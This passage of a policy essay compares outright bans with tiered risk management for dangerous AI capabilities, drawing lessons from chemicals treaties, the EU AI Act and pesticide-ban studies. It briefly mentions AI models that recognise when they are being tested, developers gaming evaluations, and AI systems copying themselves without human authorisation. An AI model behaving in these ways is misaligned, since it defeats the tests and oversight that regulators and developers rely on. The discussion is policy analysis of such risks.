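# When to Ban and When to Manage: Prohibition and Risk Tiers for Dangerous AI Capabilities, with Lessons from Chemicals Regulation

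## Bans and risk tiers in chemicals law and AI policy

Governments control dangerous chemicals with two kinds of rule, and in the past few years some have begun to apply both to artificial intelligence. A categorical prohibition, or ban, forbids a thing or practice without weighing the risk of each case. Tiered risk management, or risk tiers, leaves most things lawful but sorts them by assessed risk and imposes stricter duties on those with higher risk.

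The insecticide aldrin is a simple case of a ban. A 2001 international treaty listed it for elimination with no exemptions, so manufacturers in member countries cannot keep making it, even if they promise to handle it carefully. In AI policy, EU law bans social scoring systems that rate people over time on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.

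Most industrial chemicals fall under tiers instead. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it, and from ten tonnes must also submit a report on how people can use it safely. The EU treats software that sorts job applicants' CVs in a similar way. Companies may sell it, but from December 2027 they will first have to assess its risks, document it, log its activity and arrange for human oversight. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Risk levels*, its guide to the EU rules, that riskier applications are regulated more strictly.

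### Terms

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how severe that harm is in actual use. A sealed drum of toxic solvent presents the same hazard as an open one in a busy workshop, but a much lower risk. In EU AI law, the European Commission's *Article 3* text similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

For AI, the nearest thing to a hazard is a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. Harm follows only when someone wants to misuse the capability and the target has weak defences. So a model's score on a test of hacking skill does not show how much damage hackers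 will do with the model. A regulator can ban a capability on evidence of hazard alone, but needs some estimate of risk to place it in a tier.

Listing is the formal decision to add a substance, capability or practice to a legal list of what is banned or restricted. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026) added a restriction on the chemical 2,4-dinitrotoluene in manufactured goods in April 2026. A phase-out is a ban that takes effect in dated steps, with falling permitted amounts. An exemption is a named use that stays lawful under a ban, usually for a fixed period. When governments listed the insecticide lindane for elimination in 2009, they exempted its use as a second-line treatment for head lice and scabies.

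Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the models the term covered two years ago are now ordinary.

### Five chemical regimes

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members cut production and consumption in steps, with separate timetables for developed and developing countries, according to *The Montreal Protocol*, an overview by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP reports that the treaty has 198 parties, controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances and has led to the phase-out of 99 per cent of them. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added 18 hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

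The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, covers persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that last in the environment, build up in living tissue and travel far from their source. Annex A lists substances for elimination, while Annex B restricts others to stated purposes. DDT is in Annex B, and countries may still spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The treaty began with twelve substances or groups of substances and now covers more than thirty.

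The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, so whether the treaty allows one depends on its purpose. For example, it allows chlorine for water treatment but not for filling shells. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague, checks that members comply.

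REACH, the EU's general chemicals law of 2006, takes its name from the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Registration applies to nearly every chemical on the market in quantity. Restriction limits or forbids particular uses of a substance. Authorisation applies to "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer. When the European Commission adds one to the authorisation list, it sets a "sunset date", after which a company may use the substance only with permission for a specific purpose.

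The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and overhauled it in 2016. Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates chemicals already in commerce and must act when it finds an "unreasonable risk." Its options range from warning labels to a complete ban.

### Three ways of dividing up AI

The most detailed AI law is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. It has four levels, and the European Commission's overview of the amended law gives these examples and dates:

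| Level | What the law does | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans nine practices (Article 5) | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet for recognition databases, "nudification" apps | February 2025; December 2026 for the ninth practice, sexual material made without consent or depicting children |
| High risk | Allows sale after risk assessment, documentation, logging and human oversight | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking, robot-assisted surgery | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
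| Transparency risk | Requires disclosure | Chatbots, deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Minimal or no risk | Adds no rules | Spam filters, video games | Not applicable |

General-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents, fall under a separate scheme with two tiers. Every provider of such a model has duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers their models pose to society. A model belongs to this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* summary, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision.

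AI companies have written their own tiers. Sixteen developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have since published frontier safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must take steps such as tightening its security or holding back a release. American states have started to back this practice with legal duties. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, requires frontier developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law ties to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to set up and disclose safety frameworks and to report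 serious incidents.

Campaigners want something closer to the chemical treaties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session, urges governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers define a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisers, led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples of red lines, but the call does not endorse any particular one. They divide the examples into limits on how people use AI (no AI control over nuclear launches, no mass surveillance) and limits on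 what AI systems can do (no help with weapons of mass destruction, no copying themselves without human authorisation).

The organisers cite chemicals law as part of their case that such an agreement is possible. They point to the Montreal Protocol and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Both treaties have succeeded, but they ban things that an inspector can measure.

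### Most regimes mix the two

Almost all of these regimes combine bans with tiers or other ways of managing risk. The AI Act is a tiered law with a banned top tier. REACH and the Toxic Substances Control Act mainly manage risk, with a ban as their strongest measure. Treaties that are mainly bans also make exceptions. The Stockholm Convention has exemptions and an annex for DDT, and the Montreal Protocol only phases hydrofluorocarbons down, because some of their uses still have no replacement. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, with the tightest controls on those that have the fewest peaceful uses.

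REACH authorisation shows how far a law can combine a ban with case-by-case assessment. After the sunset date, using a listed substance is unlawful, but a company can apply to continue. It can argue that it adequately controls the risks or, failing that, that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

The AI Act's bans have similar exceptions. In the original text of Article 5, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has three: searches for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction, the prevention of imminent threats to life or of terrorist attacks, and the pursuit of suspects in serious crimes. The Act manages the risks of these exempted uses by requiring police to assess the effect on fundamental rights first and to get approval from a court or an independent authority.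 In an urgent case they may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The rules on emotion recognition depend on the setting. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but in most other settings the same software is classed as high-risk rather than banned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes from the Commission's guidelines that the Act prohibits practices rather than technologies, and that most systems exempted from a ban are classed as high-risk.

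The newest prohibition, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), goes further. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system without significant technical modification and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. For the maker of an ordinary image generator, the ban therefore works much like a duty to install filters and keep them working.

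Company frameworks and proposed red lines are similarly conditional. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a model that reaches the framework's critical level of cyberattack ability, but only until the company has specified safeguards that meet its standard. The signatories at Seoul promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as things never to permit, but the wording of several of its examples allows exceptions. One would forbid the "uncontrolled" release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which does not rule out controlled release.

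Governments therefore have to decide what to ban and how narrow the exemptions should be. Current law bans very little in frontier AI. The red lines campaign's organisers report that the same six concerns came up at each of their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Article 5 of the AI Act touches on the last two. It does not ban models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Instead, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such dangers. The Act does not cover purely military systems or research and development before release, which is when a model acquires most of its capabilities.

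### A substance has a structure and a capability does not

Dangerous AI capabilities are harder to ban than most chemicals because they are harder to define and test for. Aldrin, for example, is a single molecule with its own number in the international chemical registry (309-00-2), and a competent laboratory can tell whether a sample contains it. The answer will be the same next year, regardless of who owns the sample or what they intend to do with it.

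Testers cannot examine an AI model in that way, so they set it tasks and infer its abilities from the results. Jackson and colleagues note that a single benchmark score may blend different abilities, that results can be hard to reproduce, and that models now reach the top of many tests, which then no longer distinguish between them. The 22 experts at their workshop also worried about developers gaming the tests and about models that can tell when they are being tested. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. The thresholds are often vague, too. "Meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon is a sensible thing to worry about, but two inspectors could disagree about whether the same model provides it.

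An AI model's capabilities can also change after release. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that may adapt once it is in use. *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life and depend on factors such as its autonomy and its access to tools. A model that passed its tests in March may be able to do much more in September because someone has retrained it on specialist data or connected it to other software, whereas aldrin does not become more poisonous when a customer buys better equipment.

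The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may therefore change over time. Under that definition, a model could in principle drop out of the set because its competitors improved, even if its own capabilities stayed the same. The threshold of 10^25 operations is the closest equivalent in AI law to a chemical registry number, since an auditor can estimate how much computing power a training run used. But a model may be more or less dangerous than that figure suggests.

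The contrast has limits, because toxicologists also infer harm from tests and argue about the results for years. Chemical lists do not always name single molecules, either. The Stockholm Convention, for example, covers the industrial chemical PFOA together with its salts and related compounds. But chemical regulators have usually settled which substance is in question before they argue about its harm. An AI regulator may first have to establish whether the model has the capability, and then how much harm would follow from it.

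The difficulty is much smaller when regulating uses. If an organisation applies social scoring to people, an investigator can examine its records and contracts and interview complainants without measuring what the underlying model can do.

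## How to decide between a ban and risk tiers

When a regulator has established that an AI model has a dangerous capability, or that companies are selling a dangerous use of a model, it has to either forbid that capability or use or permit it with legal duties attached. A simple way to choose is to add up society's losses under each policy, including the harm that would still happen, and pick the policy with the lower total.

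### The comparison rule

Let q be the chance that an AI capability or chemical causes harm over some period, say ten years, if nobody controls it, and let H be the size of that harm in money. The expected harm without controls is q × H. Any policy leaves a fraction of that harm in place, the residual share, which is r_T under tiers and r_B under a ban. Harm remains under tiers when companies misjudge a risk or skimp on safeguards, and under a ban when people break the law, move abroad or switch to a harmful substitute.

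Each policy also has running costs for inspections, tests and paperwork, written C_T for tiers and C_B for a ban. In addition to its running costs, a ban gives up V, the benefit that tiers would keep.

In total, tiers cost society r_T × q × H + C_T, while a ban costs r_B × q × H + V + C_B. The ban is better when its total is lower, and rearranging the terms gives:

(r_T − r_B) × q × H > V + (C_B − C_T)

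The left side is the additional harm that the ban prevents, and the right side is what it costs to prevent it.

Suppose that for a hypothetical technology, q is 1% and H is $100 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Banning it would mean losing $150 million of benefits, and both policies cost the same to run.

| | Tiers | Ban with few substitutes | Ban with harmful substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
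| Residual share | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Remaining expected harm | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Benefit given up | None | $150 million | $150 million |
| Total cost, leaving out running costs | $300 million | $250 million | $350 million |

If there are few substitutes, the ban prevents $200 million of harm at a cost of $150 million, so it is the better choice. If users move to dangerous substitutes, the ban prevents only $100 million of harm and is the worse choice. The break-even value of r_B is 0.15. A regulator who is right about the danger could therefore still choose wrongly by slightly underestimating the harm from substitutes.

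A larger H strengthens the case for a ban only if the ban would remove more of the harm than tiers would, though people often argue for a ban from the size of the danger alone. If a national ban moves an activity to another country and the harm still arrives from there, the share of harm left under a ban (r_B) may be as high as the share left under tiers (r_T), so a larger H would make no difference to the choice. Researchers can estimate these shares for some chemicals from deaths before and after a ban, but most AI capabilities have no such record.

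V is also easy to overestimate or underestimate. If farmers can replace a banned insecticide with one that works nearly as well, V is the difference in cost and yield, which may be small even if the crop is worth billions. But *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its beneficial ones. Finding flaws in software, for example, helps people repair it as well as attack it, so V is likely to be much higher for a ban on that skill than for a ban on selling ready-made attack tools.

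### Hard limits

Economists have for decades studied a related choice between limiting the quantity of a harmful activity and putting a price on it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better if the regulator does not know exactly what reducing the harm will cost companies. A pollution tax fixes the price, and companies then clean up more or less depending on their costs. This saves money when cleanup turns out to be expensive, but the regulator does not control the amount of pollution. A quota fixes that amount and lets the cost vary.

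Let c be the rate at which each extra unit of clean-up gets more expensive, and b the rate at which the benefit of each extra unit falls. Weitzman's result, in simplified notation, is that the advantage of a price over a quota is approximately

σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The quota is better when b is larger than c, which means that a small error in the amount of pollution does a lot of damage. One of Weitzman's examples is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Near that point it is worth paying more for certainty. He also noticed an asymmetry in the formula. Prices can be a disastrous choice in many more situations than quotas can, so planners who are unsure of the curves may prefer quotas because they are better for avoiding "very bad planning mistakes".

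Weitzman's result applies only partly to AI, because risk tiers are not taxes. Tiers do resemble a tax in one way, since a company that meets its duties can usually decide how widely to sell its product, so the regulator does not control the total. A ban also differs from Weitzman's quota, which is set at the level that is best for society and not necessarily at zero. His argument supports a ban if even a small amount of the activity does great damage. If the damage is mild up to some level and then climbs steeply, his argument supports a hard limit just below that level, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban.

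### Enforcement and clear wording

A ban can be worth having because it is easy to enforce, even when a more flexible rule would be better in theory. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, use the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. A Sunday tax would let the keenest customers still buy alcohol by paying extra. But shops could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them. With a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbour can report a violation.

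In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer earns a reward for each conviction. Proving a violation in court is expensive under either a ban or a tax, but finding an unpaid tax costs extra. If the reward covers both costs, the tax is best because it keeps the worthwhile producers in business. If the reward covers only the cost of going to court, nobody enforces the tax, and only a ban works. The ban closes down some worthwhile producers, but it still beats doing nothing, because they assume that the industry does more harm than good if everyone operates freely. If the reward is lower still, neither rule works.

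They accept that simple limits encourage evasion. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through complicated swap contracts with Western firms instead.

For AI, the argument is strongest for things that outsiders can see. Anyone can find and complain about an app that advertises fake nude images of real people, just as they can with the shop open on Sunday. But to find a model's latent ability to help with biological weapons, an inspector needs much the same tests that a tiered system would require, so a ban would be no cheaper to run. Some violations would also go unnoticed, which raises r_B.

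Clear wording also saves money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court or agency sets afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Since a law is drafted once but interpreted in every case, a rule tends to be cheaper overall for common situations that resemble each other.

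Both bans and tiers can be written as rules or standards. The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images depends partly on whether a provider's safeguards were "reasonable and adequate", which is a standard. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for putting a general-purpose model in its upper tier is a rule. A vague ban can therefore cost more to administer than a precise tier.

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, study a regulator that infers from companies' behavior how expensive compliance is for them. This helps the regulator set sensible requirements later, but a company that is large relative to its market can behave strategically to get a weaker standard. A rule fixed in advance avoids this problem. Frontier AI developers could do this because they are few and large, and regulators depend on them for much of the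 evidence about which safeguards are practical.

### Economic models of AI regulation

Two groups of economists have modelled this choice directly for AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is greater the more capable the new technology has become.

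Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. When the potential damage is large, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it would do more damage and a short delay loses little of its long-run benefit. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20% and assume that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8%.

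Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A single tax for the whole economy needs less information, but it cannot stop the most dangerous sectors from adopting first if adoption is profitable there. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their benchmark case, some temporary ban on adoption in the sectors with the highest potential damage is better than no regulation, but they do not prove that a ban is better than well-designed tiers. Their policy combines a ban for the most dangerous sectors, which ends on a set date, with free choice for the rest.

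The timescales depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. If people instead learn mainly from use, a ban also delays the evidence that would justify lifting it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited group first. In this model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. Making developers pay for damage afterwards does not solve the problem, because an optimist does not expect to pay. Taxing the expected damage in advance would work only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

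The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first permits full release or requires a limited test, then uses the results to approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of limited release to learn about risks. If a release is irreversible, the best policy is simply to permit algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid all others.

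The model is weaker when applied to the most dangerous capabilities. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to the public is proportional to the number of users, so a small test is fairly safe. That is reasonable for misinformation or fraud, but a single user might be able to carry out a biological attack. For such a capability, the regulator would need to choose the testers and control their access, and even a successful test would provide little evidence of what a malicious user might do.

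The paper's conclusions have also changed with its assumptions. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and they favoured testing combined with liability for damage. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, a summary from Northwestern University's business school, reported that banning "risky" applications was unlikely to work on its own. The 2026 version gives much more weight to approval and withdrawal. These models help show which facts matter, but they are not strong evidence for any particular law.

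### When q and H are unknown

One objection to the comparison rule is that nobody knows the numbers it requires. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's most extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100.

A regulator can sometimes get around this by calculating the value of q at which a ban breaks even. In the illustrative example, the ban with few substitutes breaks even when q is 0.75%, so the regulator needs to know only whether q is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating q exactly. But if credible estimates of q run from 0.1% to 10%, the ban saves anything from $20 million to $2 billion, and the calculation does not show whether it is worthwhile.

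Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case. In their model, a regulator does not know what a developer will learn about a technology, or how quickly, and the developer wants to go further than the regulator would. The best policy is an up-front fee, no additional charge as research proceeds, and a hard limit on how far the research can go. Below the limit, the developer has every reason to stop if the news is bad. The limit addresses the case where no disaster has happened yet and the developer grows just confident enough to continue, though the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. Without a hard limit, the losses in this case can be unboundedly large.

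This is probably the best formal argument for strict rules under deep uncertainty, but it does not support a permanent ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo let the limit move as the regulator learns, and they call holding up technology forever "a different kind of tragedy". The regulator should base changes to the limit on its own evidence rather than on the developer's growing confidence, so it needs its own experts.

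### Irreversible harm

Expected-value reasoning treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. That is sensible for a society that takes many independent risks of this size and can recover from each, but much less so if one bad outcome would end the society or damage it permanently.

Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. The ban with harmful substitutes, for example, costs $50 million more than it saves when q is 1%. Suppose that 1% is the average of two equally likely values, 0.1% and 1.9%. Over ten years the ban would save only $10 million at the lower value but $190 million at the higher one, so its $150 million cost would be worthwhile only at the higher value. Suppose also that scientists can find out which value is correct, and that nobody can reverse a release.

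A temporary ban now looks better than it did. If the news is bad, the regulator keeps the ban and society gains $40 million. If the news is good, the regulator lifts the ban, and society has lost about $14 million for each year of waiting. With even odds, waiting is worthwhile if the news arrives within about 2.8 years. If the regulator could reverse a release, it would do better to permit the release first and reverse it on bad news, provided that people learn as quickly either way. The same danger can therefore justify both a temporary ban on publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can copy once they are public) and a supervised trial of the same model on the developer's own servers.

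For the worst outcomes, a regulator can set a ceiling on their probability before comparing costs. It rejects any policy that leaves the probability above the ceiling and uses the comparison rule to choose among the rest. Many proposed red lines make sense under this approach. But the ceiling alone does not require a ban, because strict tiers might also keep the probability below it.

### Precaution and its critics

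The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The argument for this is that a government can later lift a mistaken ban on a safe product, but may have to live for generations with a persistent pollutant it wrongly permitted. Developers also tend to know more than the regulator and profit from going ahead, so it seems fair for them to supply the evidence.

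In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle offer no guidance, because a ban creates risks as well as preventing them. Banning DDT, one of his examples, protects wildlife and perhaps human health, but in some poor countries it may also remove an effective defence against malaria. A principle that forbids every serious risk would therefore forbid both spraying DDT and banning it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the danger most vivid to them.

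There are similar cases in AI regulation. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting automated decisions because of bias may return those decisions to people, who are also biased. A ban on AI models with advanced knowledge of viruses could slow the design of vaccines as well as weapons. These losses belong in V, which in an extreme case could include a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented.

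Sunstein's reply refutes a principle based only on the risks of going ahead, but it does not show that the risks on each side are equal. He accepts special precautions against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of those precautions. The comparison rule is compatible with this position because it includes the harm that a ban prevents, the harm that substitutes cause and the benefits that are lost under the ban.

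Adam Thierer and other libertarian critics of precaution go much further. They favour "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes as an approach in which governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. This is attractive when harms are small enough for courts to put right afterwards. It would work poorly in the illustrative case above, because a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to worry about the other $90 billion.

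### Prohibitions that rest on rights

Some bans do not depend on weighing benefits against harms. A government can forbid people to make fake nude images of their colleagues without knowing how much they enjoy it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act justifies the original Article 5 bans as protecting human dignity, equality and other fundamental rights. On this view, the enjoyment a person gets from violating a right should not count towards V, and many small benefits to others cannot outweigh the violation.

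The comparison rule cannot settle whether a practice wrongs someone in a way that no benefit could justify, so a regulator should ask that first. If it does, the regulator should ban the practice and use cost estimates only to decide how to enforce the ban. But lawmakers often disagree about which rights are absolute, and in practice they weigh many rights against other interests. The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police rests on fundamental rights, but to write its exceptions, lawmakers had to decide that some benefits justified the intrusion.

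## Pesticides and asbestos: bans compared with controlled use

To use the comparison rule, a regulator needs to know how much harm remains under a ban and how much under controls. For most hazards nobody knows both figures, because governments tend to pick one policy and keep it. Toxic farm pesticides and asbestos are exceptions because some governments banned them while others relied on licences, locked storage or exposure limits, and researchers have studied the results. Bans usually did better, but a few controls worked about as well, and much of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures.

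### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In parts of rural Asia, pesticides account for a large share of suicide deaths. Sri Lanka had banned many of the most toxic ones by the late 1990s. In 2008 it announced a three-year phase-out of imports of two insecticides and a weedkiller involved in many of the remaining deaths.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to estimate the effect. After adjusting for age and sex, it estimated the trend in deaths from 2001 to 2010 using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. It then extended the trend to 2015 and compared it with the actual figures.

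Pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 4.2 in 2015. The 2015 rate was 0.49 times what the earlier trend predicted (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62), or about 937 fewer deaths that year. The overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000.

Suicides by other means rose by only 2%, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. But the rate had been falling, and in 2015 it was above that earlier trend by 23% (394 deaths) according to the paper's table, or 43% (645 deaths) according to its text. Across all methods, Knipe and colleagues estimate 495 fewer suicides than expected in 2015, with a range of 191 to 828.

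These figures suggest that roughly 0.49 of the expected pesticide deaths remained after the ban, if the ban caused none of the additional deaths by other means. If only the net reduction of 495 deaths counts, this residual share rises to about 0.7. The ban prevented many deaths in either case, but at the higher figure it would be much more closely matched with a good system of controls.

### What trends can and cannot show

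No one can observe what would have happened in Sri Lanka without the bans. Unemployment was falling during the same years, and health care may have been improving. Knipe and colleagues doubt that either could explain such an abrupt change, but their estimate still depends on which trend they extend. The 2015 ratio was 0.29 when they counted the bans' effect from 2008 and 0.52 when they counted it from 2012. They warn that one country's time series is weak evidence of cause, and that the same pattern in several places would be more convincing.

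Other countries have mostly seen the same pattern. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies from 2017 onwards, all from Asia. In every study, pesticide suicides fell after new restrictions, by between 28% and 91.9%.

The top figure is misleading because it measures the change in pesticides' share of all suicides over 34 years, without adjusting for existing trends. It comes from Japan, where regulators restricted a concentrated weedkiller in 1986 and approved a weaker product in its place. The six studies that did adjust for trends found falls of 28% to 60.5%. Rubbo and colleagues judged only one of the nine studies at low risk of bias on every criterion, and five at high risk on at least one.

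Taiwan's long-term fall in pesticide suicides can mislead readers about which bans worked. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that these suicides fell by 67% between 1987 and 2010, while the government banned dozens of pesticide formulations. Rubbo and colleagues nevertheless regard those bans as a failure for suicide prevention, because the bans did not cover the products responsible for the deaths. Taiwan began banning the most important of these products in 2018, and in 2019 there were 37% fewer pesticide suicides than expected.

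Comparisons within a country are more persuasive, because a national change in medical care or record-keeping would probably have affected both urban and rural areas. In China's less urbanised areas, pesticide suicides had been rising and began to fall after the bans, while in more urbanised areas they were already falling and the trend did not visibly change. South Korea had a similar split between countryside and city. However, the link between bans and fewer suicides there became marginal once researchers adjusted for pesticide sales, unemployment, the size of the farming population and several other factors.

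A ban could also shift deaths to other causes without reducing the total. Only five of the studies in Rubbo and colleagues' review measured all suicides, and four of those found a decrease. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by almost half after regional bans, but total suicides rose by 3%. Lim and colleagues looked for such a shift across 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds. The slope of their graph would have been −1 if every death prevented had reappeared under another cause, but it was −0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Increases in deaths from other causes therefore probably result more from separate trends than from the restrictions, although this comparison cannot rule out a shift in a particular country.

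### Licences and locked boxes

Lim and colleagues' review covered 62 studies from 26 countries, including some where governments had kept a pesticide on sale but required buyers to hold an occupational licence. Bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than licences did. For countries with enough data, the reviewers divided the rate about five years after the policy by the rate in the year before it:

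| Country or region | Policy | Ratio of pesticide suicide rates, after to before | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Licence, 1960 | 0.37 | 0.24–0.59 |
| Germany | Withdrawal, about 1984 | 0.42 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Sri Lanka | Bans, 2008–2011 | 0.46 | 0.43–0.49 |
| South Korea | Ban, 2011–2012 | 0.51 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Inner Mongolia, China | Bans, 2011–2012 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Bangladesh | Bans, 2000 | 0.69 | 0.66–0.71 |
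| Crete, Greece | Withdrawal, 2003 | 0.86 | 0.31–2.36 |

Finland's licence has the lowest ratio in the table. The case against licensing rests mainly on Britain and Ireland, which introduced licences for a weedkiller in the 1970s and then had more deaths. Britain had between five and ten deaths in 1971 and 30 in 1977, while Ireland's rose from seven to 13 in two years. These numbers are too small for a reliable ratio. The licences and bans also covered different chemicals in different periods, with the licences dating from 1960 to 1975 and the bans from 1984 to 2012, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the two policies than it first appears.

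Safer storage is another kind of control, and the World Health Organization and the pesticide industry had both promoted it as a way to prevent these deaths. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, a randomised trial of 180 village clusters in rural Sri Lanka. They gave lockable containers to households that farmed or used pesticides in half of the clusters, and changed nothing in the other half. The trial covered 53,382 households with nearly 224,000 people, and the team distributed 20,457 containers.

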